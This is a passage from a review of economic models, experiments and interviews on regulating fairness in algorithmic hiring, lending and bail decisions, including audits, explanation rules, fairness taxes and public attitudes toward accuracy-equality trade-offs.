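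Suppose each employer has 100 jobs and 200 applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from the disadvantaged group B. In either group, someone who passes a work test will produce 10 and someone who fails will produce 8. In group A 60 people pass, and in group B 40 do. Whether or not they pass the test, 80% of applicants in group A have a driving licence, compared with 20% in group B. A licence adds 4 to a worker's output in driving jobs and nothing in office jobs. A prejudiced employer counts the output of group B at half its value.

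Without any rules, a prejudiced office employer hires all of group A, because it values group A members who failed the test at 8 and group B members who passed at 5. If the regulator bans the use of group membership and allows only the test, the employer has to judge all passers together. The 60 passers from group A are worth 10 each to it and the 40 from group B are worth 5, for an average of 8. The people who failed average 5.6. The employer therefore hires the 100 passers, as an unprejudiced employer would.

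If the employer may also ask about licences, it can use them to avoid group B. Most people who passed without a licence are from group B, so the employer values them at 6.4 on average. Most people who failed but have a licence are from group A, so it values them at 6.9. It now hires the 100 licence holders.

| | Office job, unprejudiced employer | Office job, prejudiced employer | Driving job, either employer |
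|---|---|---|---|
| Licences allowed: output | 1,000 | 912 | 1,312 |
| Licences allowed: hires from A and B | 60 and 40 | 80 and 20 | 80 and 20 |
| Licences banned: output | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,224 |
| Licences banned: hires from A and B | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 |

Allowing licences costs 88 at each prejudiced office employer, and banning them costs 88 at each driving employer. The regulator should therefore allow them only if driving employers outnumber prejudiced office employers. In general, the loss from any list of permitted characteristics is

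(output lost for want of useful information) + q × (output lost because prejudiced companies choose differently)

where q is the share of companies that are prejudiced. A longer list improves prediction but gives prejudiced companies more ways to exclude people. Rambachan and colleagues call this the flexibility trade-off. They prove that if prejudice is strong enough to change how companies rank applicants, some discrimination survives even under the best list.

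### What full disclosure changes

Suppose companies use algorithms and must show the regulator their training data, training procedure and decision rule. In the model, the regulator learns from this audit which characteristics predict output at each company, so it no longer needs a single list. It can let employers with driving jobs use licences and forbid office employers to do so, while still banning the use of group membership everywhere. Every employer in the example, prejudiced or not, then makes the most productive hires.

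Rambachan and colleagues measure discrimination as the share of prejudiced companies that decide differently from an unprejudiced company in the same position. With full audits, this share falls to zero. The regulator doesn't need to know which companies are prejudiced, because it can compare companies that face the same relationship between characteristics and output. If one of them uses a characteristic that does not predict output, the only remaining reason to use it is to screen people out.

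Disclosing the decision rule alone does not achieve this. An employer hiring drivers and a prejudiced employer hiring office staff both follow the rule of hiring licence holders, and the regulator cannot tell from the rule which of them has a good reason for it. The flexibility trade-off is therefore unchanged. In slides on the model, Rambachan and colleagues point out that a written rule is still useful in practice. Human recruiters have no written rule, and to infer one reliably from their decisions, a regulator may need a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of characteristics.

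### What the result assumes

Eliminating discrimination in the model does not equalize hiring. After the audit, employers filling driving jobs still hire 80 people from group A and 20 from group B. The regulator accepts this gap because it only wants prejudiced companies to behave like unprejudiced ones. A planner who gave extra weight to group B would not be satisfied with that result.

The proof also depends on how the groups differ. People with the same relevant characteristics must be equally productive on average in both groups, or else banning the use of group membership would discard useful information. The characteristics of productive people must also be more common in the advantaged group. If instead 80 people in group B passed the test and only 20 in group A did, the prejudiced office employer would value passers at 6 on average and failers at 7.2. It would then hire the people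 who failed, even if it knew only the test results. Finally, the permitted characteristics must not reveal group membership exactly. If they did, a company could discriminate as it liked with a rule that never mentioned group. A credit file with hundreds of entries comes closer to revealing group membership than a test result and a licence do.

The audit has to be reliable. Rambachan and colleagues assume that the training data are a random sample of the population, which is rarely true of lenders' or employers' records. They also assume that companies can't manipulate the relationship the audit uncovers. For example, an employer might add a little unnecessary driving to an office job so that having a driving licence would actually predict performance.

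The most important assumption for comparing companies with planners is that everyone agrees on the goal. The profit-seeking lender in the earlier loan example would pass an audit because it used only the chance of repayment and treated both groups alike, even though the planner would have lent to everyone. A company that predicts patients' medical costs instead of their health could also pass, because the characteristics it chose predict cost. Full disclosure would at least reveal the target, but the regulator would then need the power to change it and a reason to prefer another. Rambachan and colleagues leave this problem to future research.

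### When the regulator wants a different prediction

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) drops two of these assumptions. The regulator may want a different score from the one the company would choose, and the company's model is too complicated to disclose in full. The regulator sees only a simplified explanation of how the score varies on average with a few chosen variables.

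A regulator can require a model simple enough to inspect completely, which gives it full control but makes predictions worse. Or it can allow a complex model and regulate only an explanation based on a few chosen variables. The regulator then decides how those variables affect the score, and the company decides everything else. Blattner and colleagues prove that the regulator does better with the complex model whenever its disagreement with the company is easier to describe in a few variables than its ideal score is.

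Suppose the regulator dislikes a gap between the average scores of a majority and a minority. Let f(x) be the most accurate score for someone with characteristics x, g(x) the share of people with those characteristics who belong to the majority, a the majority's share of the whole population, and λ the strength of the regulator's dislike. The regulator's ideal score is

f(x) − [λ/(2a(1 − a))] × (g(x) − a)

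If the majority is 80% of the population and λ is 0.032, the fraction in square brackets equals 0.1. When equal numbers of majority and minority members share an applicant's characteristics, g(x) is 50% and the applicant's score is 3 percentage points higher than the most accurate prediction. The disagreement between the company and the regulator depends only on g(x), so the regulator should ask about the variables that best predict group membership. Most explanation tools instead pick the variables that best account for the score overall. A hiring manager's explanation might show how the score depends on a college degree but leave out gaps in a résumé, even if those gaps are what put women at a disadvantage.

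Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 US credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. They trained a complex model on more than 500 variables to predict default within two years. With no regulation, the lender's approval rate was 4.5 percentage points higher for non-minority applicants than for minority applicants. A simple, fully transparent model reduced the gap by only one point and predicted default considerably worse. A complex model with a standard explanation reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and one with a targeted explanation reduced it almost to zero while still predicting well.

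The results are good evidence against requiring simple models, but they come from a simulated regulator, and the theory assumes that the regulator knows the data as well as the lender does. The approval gap also compares only how often each group is approved, so closing it doesn't necessarily give creditworthy people in each group the same chance of a loan.

A company's goal can also affect how people behave. *Classification in Equilibrium* (Penn and Patty, 2025) studies a designer who announces a rule before people decide whether to comply with some standard, such as driving carefully. As in Komiyama and Shimao's model, people's incentive to comply depends on how much more often the rule rewards those who comply than those who don't.

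Penn and Patty prove that a designer who wants only accurate decisions may do better by rewarding people who look non-compliant than by rewarding those who look compliant. For example, an insurer might pay a scoring firm for accuracy in a place where 10% of people drive carefully without any incentive. If the firm classes everyone as careless, it is right 90% of the time. It could instead recommend a discount for the worst-looking records, which belong to 1% of careful drivers and 3% of careless ones. Careful driving would then slightly reduce a person's chance of a discount. If the careful share fell to 7% as a result, the firm would be right 90.3% of the time, because drivers would behave more alike.

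An insurer that paid for the accidents would not want this, so the danger comes mainly from designers who are rewarded for accuracy itself. Such a designer could also encourage good behaviour in one group and discourage it in another while pursuing the same goal for both, so an audit for prejudice would find none. Some other goals avoid the problem, such as requiring that a minimum share of the people rewarded be compliant. In their later paper, Penn and Patty propose two direct limits on the designer. "Equal stakes" rules out different rewards or penalties for different groups, and "aligned incentives" means that the rule must not discourage compliance in any group. If the stakes are equal, a regulator could check the incentives by testing whether compliers in each group are rewarded at least as often as non-compliers. This test requires error rates but not access to the algorithm's code.

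### Rules about inputs and rules about outcomes

Cowgill and Tucker argue that regulators should generally judge algorithms by their results and leave the design to companies. They compare this to environmental policy, where economists tend to prefer a tax on emissions to a law that requires factories to install particular equipment. Under such a law, a company can comply without reducing pollution, and it gains nothing from inventing something better.

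Banning a variable is the most common input rule, and it can backfire. Cowgill and Tucker cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr, which found that when laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records, employers relied more on characteristics correlated with a record, including race. *Algorithmic Fairness: A Tale of Two Approaches* (Gans, 2025) describes a result by Liang and colleagues in which the effect of a ban depends on what else the company knows. Excluding test scores from admissions lowers welfare if the designer can use group membership, but if the designer can't, a planner who cares about fairness may want to exclude them.

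Reading an algorithm's code can also mislead a regulator. In Cowgill's hiring experiment, the algorithm appeared to mark down applicants from less prestigious colleges, yet it helped them, because human recruiters marked them down even more. Cowgill and Tucker add that published algorithms are easier for applicants to manipulate and for rivals to copy, and may help competitors collude. These objections to publication apply less to Rambachan and colleagues' audit, in which companies disclose their algorithms to the regulator, not the public.

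The right outcome can be hard to choose, though. In the hiring example, the prejudiced office employer's recruits produce 9.2 on average if they are from group A and 8.8 if they are from group B, which could suggest that the employer favours group B. The employer also passes Becker's test for bias, since the weakest recruit from either group produces 8. Selection rates do not identify the prejudice either, because unprejudiced driving employers also hire 80 people from one group and 20 from the other. The results for the people hired do not show the discrimination because the employer discriminates by turning away better applicants.

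Cowgill and Tucker's preferred method, an experiment that compares two ways of selecting people, would show a regulator whether hiring by the test alone raises or lowers an employer's output, without the regulator seeing any code. At the office employer, this change would raise output from 912 to 1,000 and double hires from group B. At a driving employer, it would also double hires from group B, but output would fall from 1,312 to 1,224. The regulator would need to know which alternative to try, and some employer would have to hire people it might otherwise have rejected.

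Blattner and colleagues give another reason not to rely on outcomes alone. Outcomes arrive late and depend partly on luck. A lender's loans may fail because it chose badly or because there was a recession, and if the regulator fines the lender in both cases, the lender may become too cautious. They recommend combining penalties for bad results with checks on the algorithm before it is used.

### A tax on unfair pricing

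A regulator can also tax companies for unfair outcomes. *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (Thibodeau, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) simulates companies that charge high-, middle- and low-income customers different prices. Each company has a fairness score between 0 and 1, which is higher when similar shares of each income group buy from it. The score determines the percentage of profit the company pays in tax. Under a simple linear schedule with 20 brackets, a company with a score of 0.78 pays 20%. A learning algorithm then looks for a better schedule, with a penalty for straying far from the linear one.

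The regulator ultimately cares about people who buy from no company. Thibodeau and colleagues prove that if each of n companies has a gap of at most ε between income groups, the gap in the share of people who buy from none of them is at most nε. This lets the regulator tax companies separately, but the guarantee is fairly weak. Five lenders with gaps of 5 percentage points each could leave a 25-point gap in who gets credit.

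The simulations cover two health insurers and five lenders. Income-group sizes come from US data, while the researchers chose the costs and price sensitivities to represent each market. Profit is after tax and relative to what a cartel would earn.

| | No tax | Linear tax | Learned tax | Cartel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit: profit | 0.630 | 0.551 | 0.622 | 1.000 |
| Credit: fairness | 0.660 | 0.712 | 0.767 | 0.709 |
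| Credit: people who buy nothing | 17.3% | 15.9% | 21.8% | 39.5% |
| Credit: "welfare" | 0.416 | 0.392 | 0.477 | 0.709 |
| Insurance: profit | 0.697 | 0.642 | 0.707 | 1.000 |
| Insurance: fairness | 0.821 | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.851 |
| Insurance: people who buy nothing | 13.7% | 12.0% | 12.1% | 33.5% |
| Insurance: "welfare" | 0.572 | 0.575 | 0.633 | 0.851 |

In the credit market, the learned tax made lending fairer and barely reduced profit, but it left more people without credit overall. Fewer low-income people went without, but more middle- and high-income people did, so part of the gain in fairness came from harming the groups that had been better served. Thibodeau and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest measuring consumers' gains instead. In insurance, the linear tax was as fair as the learned one and left about as few people uncovered.

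The welfare measure is a more basic weakness. It multiplies after-tax profit by fairness, so it ignores both the tax revenue and what customers gain from a loan or a policy. A cartel scores best on this measure in both markets, even though it leaves more than twice as many people without a loan or policy as having no tax does. A social planner who counted everyone's interests would be unlikely to agree, and might well prefer the linear tax in the credit market. *Fairness Incentives in Response to Unfair Dynamic Pricing* (Thibodeau, Nekoei and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier version of the model that returns the revenue to consumers as subsidies, which is closer to what a planner would want.

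### Returning decisions to people

All these models assume that the company stays in the market, and all but the fairness tax assume that it keeps using an algorithm. But a company that fears penalties can, as Cowgill and Tucker put it, "let the humans decide". A rule that punishes bias only where it is easy to measure may therefore push companies towards more biased methods.

The hiring example shows why a prejudiced company might do this. The office employer counts group B's output at half value, so it values its own choice of licence holders at 824 and the choice an audit would force on it at 800. If it can avoid the audit by relying on human recruiters, it will adopt an algorithm only if the algorithm brings at least 24 in other benefits, such as lower recruitment costs. The companies that an audit would change most therefore have the most reason to avoid one. Unprejudiced companies may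 also avoid audits if they fear that an inspector will wrongly accuse them.

Some evidence suggests that companies and other organisations react this way to records that others could use against them. Cowgill and Tucker cite a study by Miller and Tucker, which found that US hospitals were a third less likely to adopt electronic medical records after their states made such records easier to use in court. That study concerned malpractice claims, so it supports the mechanism but does not show how often companies abandon algorithms over fairness. Gans writes that loan officers override lending algorithms more often when the algorithms have fairness constraints, but he cites no study for this.

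A regulator can reduce a company's incentive to switch between human and algorithmic decisions by applying the same standard to both. The fairness tax would do this automatically, because it depends on who buys and not on how the company sets its prices. Full disclosure cannot apply equally to both, because a human recruiter has no training data or written decision rule to disclose.

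## Experiments on whether a person's role changes what they call fair

The economic models take a designer's goals as given, so they can't show whether real people change their idea of fairness when they take on a role. Psychologists have found in other settings, such as negotiation, that people's position in a dispute affects what they consider fair. Several experiments test whether people's roles similarly affect which algorithms they consider fair.

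### Choosing the algorithm and being judged by it

In *The Impact of Features Used by Algorithms on Perceptions of Fairness*, Estornell, Zhang and colleagues (2024) simulated hiring for a small online job labelling dog breeds in photographs. They asked 114 "selectors" to recommend a hiring algorithm, and told 1,404 "workers" that one of the algorithms had judged them. The algorithms that used more information about the workers were more accurate.

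| | Information used | Accuracy (small differences) | Accuracy (large differences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | Performance on a labelling test | 88.4% | 73.0% |
| Algorithm 2 | Test, eyesight and age | 91.6% | 81.9% |
| Algorithm 3 | Test, eyesight, age, parents' occupation and income | 94.7% | 94.7% |

A pilot survey of 50 people had guided the choice of information. Respondents thought that eyesight and age were relevant to the job but outside workers' control, and that parents' occupation and income were neither relevant nor controllable. Their views on what was fair to use closely matched their views on what was relevant, and were almost unrelated to what they thought workers could control.

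Each selector compared two of the algorithms. Selectors clearly preferred the more accurate one, and they called Algorithm 3 fairer than the others. When their view of fairness conflicted with accuracy, they tended to recommend the more accurate algorithm. Reminding them that fairness was important made no significant difference, though with only 114 selectors the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

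The selectors seem to have adopted the owner's objective as their standard of fairness, since they treated accurate hiring as fair hiring. Kasy and Abebe criticize predictive parity for doing the same. The selectors had no profit at stake, since each received a flat 50 cents plus a share of whatever the workers later gave them.

The workers took the labelling test, supplied any other information their algorithm supposedly used, and learned whether they had been hired for a little more paid work. They then rated the procedure and decided whether to share a $1 bonus with the selector. Hired workers rated the procedure as fairer, which Estornell and colleagues note is consistent with *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020). But they were no more likely than rejected workers to share the bonus and hardly distinguished between the algorithms.

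Rejected workers did distinguish between the algorithms. Among those who had not seen the accuracy figures, fewer shared anything with the selector under Algorithm 3 than under the other two. Among those who had seen them, more shared under Algorithms 2 and 3 than under Algorithm 1. When the differences in accuracy were large, workers were still more likely to share under Algorithm 2 than under Algorithm 3, which suggests that some continued to object to the use of their parents' income.

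Estornell and colleagues made up the algorithm and its accuracy figures, and hired workers at random. Random hiring makes the comparison between hired and rejected workers much more reliable, because a real algorithm would have hired people who differed from those it rejected. Workers with poor eyesight rated the procedure about one point lower on a five-point scale than other workers did. Because hiring was random, they were no less likely to be hired, so worse treatment can't explain their ratings. However, the deception meant that workers reacted only to a description of an algorithm, and nobody experienced the pattern of mistakes that a real one would make.

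The experiment is weaker evidence about the difference between selectors and workers. The researchers recruited the two groups separately instead of randomly assigning people to roles. Selectors also compared two algorithms and always saw their accuracy, whereas each worker rated one procedure, and some workers saw no accuracy figures. The clearest objection to Algorithm 3 came from workers without those figures, so part of the apparent effect of role may be an effect of information. Neither role corresponds to a planner, because nobody asked the selectors to consider the workers' welfare.

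### What job applicants want to hear

A company also has to consider how applicants will react to its description of its algorithm. For *Perceptions of Algorithmic Criteria*, Morse, Teodorescu and Bart (2024) asked 575 full-time US workers to imagine finding a suitable job advertisement with a notice about algorithmic screening. All the notices promised fair recruitment. One added that the algorithm was blind to characteristics such as race and gender, another that it equalised interview rates between groups, and a third that it equalised interview rates among qualified applicants. A control notice added nothing.

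Only the blind algorithm improved people's opinion of the procedure, with an average fairness rating of 3.57 out of 5, compared with 3.35 for the control, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. Equal selection rates scored 3.31 and equal opportunity 3.39. Many participants seem not to have noticed these two measures, so the low scores don't show that applicants reject them. People who read about equal opportunity were not significantly more likely than the control group to say that the algorithm gave qualified applicants equal opportunities.

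These applicants liked an algorithm that ignores group membership, but the planner in Rambachan and colleagues' model would let the algorithm use it. A company that wants to appear fair may therefore have a reason to advertise an approach that a planner would reject. The commercial benefit looks small, however. Interest in applying was 2.97 out of 5 with the blind algorithm and 2.86 with the control, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

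### Managers who fear a lawsuit

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, ran two studies, each with about 500 US adults who had management experience and were asked to act as a company executive. Every participant decided whether a technology company should use an algorithm for hiring and whether a bank should use one for lending. Participants read in the case descriptions (reproduced in an online appendix) that 71% of the people the hiring algorithm recommended were men, and that the lending algorithm charged Black and Latino borrowers about 0.03 percentage points more interest than white borrowers.

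In one study, some participants read a magazine essay between the two cases. One essay, which argued that algorithms cannot escape society's biases, lowered managers' recommendations to adopt the algorithm by 0.28 standard deviations and raised their estimate of the chance of a lawsuit or bad publicity by 0.19. The other essay, which argued that a biased algorithm may still be better than biased people, raised recommendations by 0.19 standard deviations.

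Information about the existing human process had a larger effect than either essay. In both cases, the human process produced bigger gaps between groups than the algorithm did. Managers who saw this before answering recommended the algorithm 0.65 standard deviations more strongly than managers who did not.

This supports the worry that companies will return decisions to people if they fear penalties for biased algorithms. It is more direct evidence than the study of hospitals and electronic records because it concerns fairness and algorithms, but the decisions were hypothetical. When managers had to answer yes or no, the pessimistic essay's effect shrank to 0.08 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant. Fear of lawsuits rose as support for the algorithm fell, but the experiment doesn't prove that one caused the other.

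In the other study, managers read an expert's report that either supported or criticised the algorithm. A favourable report raised recommendations by about 1.1 standard deviations compared with a critical one. Some reports came from a physicist and repeated their arguments in mathematical notation, while others came from a sociologist and used only words. The tables in Cowgill and colleagues' paper suggest that the mathematics made favourable reports more persuasive by only about 0.06 standard deviations on the yes-or-no question, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The paper's text gives this effect as 0.27, but that is the difference between the effect on favourable reports and the effect on critical ones, which was −0.21.

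All participants played executives at large companies. Public officials might react the same way, since agencies also face lawsuits and bad publicity, but the experiment did not test this.

### What the public wants from courts and banks

Companies and public bodies might choose differently because the public expects different things of them. The best evidence on this comes from Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*. They surveyed about 9,000 people, chosen to resemble the US population, and randomly assigned each to a bail or bank loan scenario. Respondents then chose between pairs of decision-makers, some human and some algorithmic.

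Three randomly chosen numbers described each decision-maker: the crime rate among released defendants or the default rate among borrowers, the share of low-risk white people the decision-maker wrongly jailed or refused a loan, and the same share for low-risk minority people. Bansak and Paulson defined unfairness as the gap between the last two numbers. In the loan scenario, closing this gap amounts to equal opportunity.

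The numbers ranged from 10% to 50% for bail but only from 0% to 10% for loans, so comparing the effect of a single percentage point is misleading. The table instead multiplies each published coefficient by the full range of its number, to show how many percentage points a decision-maker's chance of being chosen falls from the best value to the worst.

| | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Crime or default rate | 44 | 43 |
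| Wrong decisions about minority people | 32 | 36 |
| Wrong decisions about white people | 24 | 26 |
| Gap between the two groups | 8 | 8 |

The gap between groups mattered about equally for bail and loans, and it came last in both scenarios. It should have mattered more for bail if people expected public bodies to treat groups more equally than companies do. For bail, respondents valued eliminating a 20-point gap about as much as reducing both groups' rates of wrongful detention by 3 points. When asked directly to rank their priorities, however, 26% put equal error rates first for bail and 24% for loans, ahead of keeping those error rates low.

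Respondents still counted wrong decisions about minority people roughly a third more heavily than wrong decisions about white people, although Republicans weighed the two equally. A planner who gave minorities a higher welfare weight would behave similarly, and would place no separate value on equal error rates.

The similarity between the scenarios is reasonable but not conclusive evidence against the idea that people hold public bodies to a separate standard of fairness. Jail and loans differ in much more than who makes the decision. People might want greater fairness from public bodies but also worry more about crime than about defaults, and these could cancel out. The format may also have made the scenarios look alike. A one-point increase in defaults had about four times the effect of a one-point increase in crime, and the range for loans was a quarter as wide. Many respondents may have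 judged only whether a number was high or low compared with the others they saw.

Bansak and Paulson also randomly described the algorithms as built by either university researchers or a private firm, which had little effect on the results. This comparison is the most direct test of whether the public cares who builds an algorithm, though a university is not a government agency.

People care more about equality when researchers state the trade-off directly. In *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) asked 1,975 US adults which of two algorithms a company should use. One ignored group membership and was more accurate, and the other had a more equal impact on different groups. Respondents chose the more equal algorithm in 53.5% of cases. The share was 65% when that algorithm was 5 percentage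 points less accurate and 39% when it was 20 points less accurate. Democrats chose it about twice as often as Republicans. Bansak and Paulson's respondents had to work out the gap between groups for themselves, whereas these respondents were told its size and chose between options called "equal treatment" and "equal impact".

A follow-up made the cost to the company explicit by telling 594 people that accuracy increased a bank's profits. In one version, the more accurate algorithm wrongly refused 5% of qualified men and 25% of qualified women, while the alternative wrongly refused 15% of each. If equal numbers of men and women qualified, both algorithms would turn away the same number of good borrowers, so the alternative's extra mistakes would be loans to people who failed to repay. Across all versions, the estimated probability of choosing the more equal algorithm was 83% when it was 2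 points less accurate and 15% when it was 15 points less accurate. Many people apparently think a bank should give up some profit for equality, but not much. The experiments did not test what people think a public lender should give up.

In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,193 US residents, about half on a private setting (company hiring) and half on a public one (bail). Participants read about an algorithm that treated similar people alike, one that favoured historically marginalised groups ("affirmative"), one that favoured privileged groups, or one with no such description. The affirmative algorithm resembles a planner who gives marginalised groups extra weight.

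The type of algorithm had a large effect, accounting for about 19% of the variation in fairness ratings for hiring and 24% for bail, after setting aside the other experimental factors. Participants preferred equal treatment in both settings. In hiring, they rated the affirmative algorithm above the one that favoured privileged groups, but in bail they rated it no higher. Participants' political views changed how they rated the different algorithms in hiring, and their race did so in bail, but each accounted for only 2% to 3% of the variation. Telling participants about historical injustice had no detectable effect.

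Participants seemed to tolerate group preferences more from a company than from a court, the opposite of what one would expect if they wanted public bodies to do more to correct inequality. But any of several other differences could explain this result. Lima and colleagues ran the two settings as separate studies, and the bail participants were slightly more conservative and about three years older. Job applicants, unlike defendants, also compete for places, and releasing a defendant may affect public safety.

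### The missing direct test

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to design the same algorithm for either a company or a public agency, and no other published experiment seems to have done so. Wang and colleagues came fairly close by telling some participants that an organisation had outsourced its algorithm to a specialist company, but their participants judged an algorithm rather than designing one.

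Lending would be a good setting for the missing test because both banks and governments make loans. Researchers could give every participant the same 200 applicants, repayment records and choice of algorithms, then tell a random half that they work for a bank and the rest that they work for a public loan agency. Participants would choose what to predict, which fairness measure to meet and how much money to give up to meet it. Researchers could tell a third group to act as a planner and do whatever is best for everyone affected.

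The experiment should vary pay separately from the employer's name. Half of each group could receive a flat fee and the other half a share of the lender's returns. If bank designers chose differently even on a flat fee, the cause would be their idea of what a bank ought to do. If designers changed their choices only when they shared in the returns, the cause would be money, and an agency that paid its staff in the same way could expect the same behaviour. If neither pay nor the employer's name mattered, any real difference between institutions would have to come from something else, such as the law, competition or the data each institution holds. The researchers would need about 400 people in each group they compared to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which is similar to the effects of Cowgill and colleagues' essays.

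They could also test whether outsiders hold the two kinds of designer to different standards. For *Perceptions of fairness of algorithmic decision making* (2020), the Behavioural Insights Team, a research organisation, had two participants act as bankers who used algorithms for loan decisions. A third, independent participant could move real money from one banker to the other to punish unfair behaviour. In the same way, an outsider could move money between a bank designer and an agency designer who had made identical choices. If outsiders consistently took money from the same kind of designer, they would be applying a different standard to that designer's employer.

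People choose whether to work for a bank or a public agency, and those who choose public service may already care more about equality. Assigning roles at random would leave out this difference between real institutions. Researchers could measure it by recruiting both bankers and officials and randomly assigning members of each profession to act for a bank or a public agency.

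## What designers say in interviews and published principles

Most participants in the experiments imagined their roles, but researchers have also interviewed people who build algorithms for a living. The interviews give some idea of who in an organisation decides what counts as fair, and how much the organisation will give up for fairness.

### Technology companies

Many of these interviews concern recommender systems, which choose the videos, products or job advertisements that a website shows each user. These systems rank a long list instead of accepting or rejecting one person, and they affect both users and the people whose work is ranked, so fairness measures designed for loans and bail need adapting. Smith's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Measuring the Immeasurable*, gives two possible measures of fairness to people such as musicians. One checks whether each group gets a set share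 of the top places, which resembles equal selection rates. The other checks whether each group's exposure is proportional to its relevance to users, so it depends on merit as the company measures it. When Smith took 15 Spotify employees through a decision tree of such options, many struggled to choose because the options all seemed equally important.

Engineers who build recommender systems often invent their own measures of fairness. In 2022, Yan, Wang and colleagues interviewed 11 engineers and researchers who had built such systems at seven large technology companies for *Fairness Practices in Industry* (2025). Interviewees found academic measures hard to adapt, partly because most are designed for a few groups and a recommender system may have thousands. They relied on intuition and experience instead, and eventually wrote more than five new measures for each project. Nine of them spent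 about 5% of their working time on reducing bias, and the other two up to 10%.

Every interviewee's company had a fairness team, but most interviewees could decide whether to follow its advice. The legal team had much more power, and its refusal of a data request was final. Seven interviewees said they did not receive sensitive information such as users' race or gender. An engineer who could reject the fairness team's advice may therefore have had no direct way to check that advice.

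*Pragmatic Fairness* (Smith, Madaio and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 21 experts, 11 from industry and 10 from universities, about how companies evaluate fairness. One said that someone more senior usually makes the decision, perhaps a project or product manager who defines what counts as success. Evaluators also need executives' support, so they favour simple measures, such as comparisons between groups. They may choose groups that already matter to the business, such as large and small music producers. Without demographic data, they can use the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, to measure how unevenly a system distributes attention.

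Three interviewees described a way of balancing fairness against business goals that amounts to:

maximise F subject to B ≥ (1 − x) × B₀

Here F is the fairness measure, B is a business measure such as engagement, B₀ is its level before any change for fairness, and x is the largest loss the company will accept. One interviewee suggested a limit of a fraction of 1% of engagement. In several of the economic models, the company maximises profit subject to a fairness constraint. These interviewees reverse the objective and the constraint, so the company first decides how much loss it will accept and then maximises fairness within that limit.

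A small x may not improve fairness much. In the earlier loan example, a lender willing to lose 2% of its profit could give up 7 of its 350, which would close less than 2 points of the 32-point gap between the two groups' creditworthy applicants. If x is zero, a company considers fairness only when choosing between equally profitable models. Small concessions can achieve more in other systems, as Rolf and colleagues found when they traded a little engagement for better YouTube videos.

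Nearly half of these experts were academics, so the study doesn't show how common each practice is. But their account fits earlier research. Smith notes that Madaio and colleagues (2022) found that business imperatives often drive fairness decisions.

*Fairness On The Ground* (2021), Meta's account of its practice, describes a more orderly process. One team separated questions of value, such as how to trade off different people's interests, from empirical questions, such as whether a system achieves the chosen trade-off. The later interviews suggest that companies often have no clear procedure for settling questions of value. Yan and colleagues' interviewees had no standard way to decide when to disadvantage one group of users to benefit another.

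### Lenders

US law has prohibited discrimination in lending for about 50 years, and federal examiners inspect lenders even when nobody has complained. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists from dozens of organisations. Everyone they interviewed at a lender covered by these laws described a dedicated fair-lending team. Unlike many technology companies, lenders had formal procedures for testing models, but the tests varied widely.

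A common test is the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by another's. The profit-maximising lender in the loan example approves 50% of group A and 20% of group B, a ratio of 0.4, which would probably prompt a closer look. A lawyer at one lender described a more lenient test, in which the lender considers a model low risk if its predicted default rate for each group is in line with that group's past default rate. The lender in the loan example would pass this test because its predictions are accurate. Two lenders using different tests could therefore disagree about whether the same model needs attention.

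Lenders that find a gap often search for a less discriminatory alternative. Most remove one variable at a time and retrain the model, a method that several interviewees considered outdated. A few build thousands of models and choose the one with the smallest gap among those that perform within 1% or 2% of the original. Others accept no loss of performance. One outside specialist objected that lenders may let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, yet will not accept a similar loss in exchange for a fairer model.

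The fair-lending team advises, but the business side makes the final decision. An executive can reject a fairer model as too expensive and accept the legal risk. One lawyer did not think lenders "have to make unprofitable decisions" to reduce a gap. Another said their institution would not even review its models if there were no legal risk, and worried more about examinations than lawsuits.

These statements are in tension with Cowgill and Tucker's argument that companies already have a profit motive to reduce bias, but they don't refute it. A lender can reduce bias by improving its credit model without calling this fairness work. The interviews suggest, though, that lenders rarely pay to reduce bias beyond the point where it is profitable unless a regulator might object.

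The law also discourages some methods that could help. It prohibits lenders from basing decisions on race, and many lenders conclude that the people who build a model should not see applicants' race. One lender gives its modellers a tool that estimates bias but limits how often they can run it, in case they use repeated runs to work out the demographic data. Rambachan and colleagues' planner, by contrast, would use group membership.

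Black and colleagues did not interview anyone from smaller lenders, and they did their interviews before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, removed disparate impact from its main rule on credit discrimination. If fear of examiners motivated much of this work, lenders may now do less of it.

### Public agencies

For *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) interviewed 27 people who worked on machine-learning systems for governments in five countries outside the US. Most were public servants or contractors, in areas such as tax, policing, justice and child protection. They managed fairness mainly by controlling which variables went into a model. One tax agency's head of analytics ruled out gender, age and ethnicity on constitutional grounds. A modeller at another tax agency also avoided age and location,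 even though the law allowed both.

A modeller at a justice ministry left race out of a system that predicts reoffending, although a foreign academic had recommended including it because it was so predictive. The modeller reasoned that the ministry's data recorded convictions, not offences, and that members of some groups might be more likely to be convicted. This worry is sensible, but without race the system still predicts convictions, and its other variables may carry some of the same information as race.

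Different people made these decisions in different agencies. One police contractor built models with and without sensitive variables, showed the police department how much accuracy each variable added, and let the department choose. A regional police department asked its ethics committee how to use a ranked list of vulnerable victims, and the committee recommended working down the list in order.

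Agencies sometimes gave up accuracy, but often to keep their models simple. Two tax agencies had the skills to build more complex models but often chose simpler ones that their colleagues would understand and accept. The police contractor agreed on an accuracy target of about 75% and then reduced 18,000 variables to eight. Company evaluators who choose simple measures to win over executives face much the same problem, so the need for managers' approval can shape fairness work even without a profit motive.

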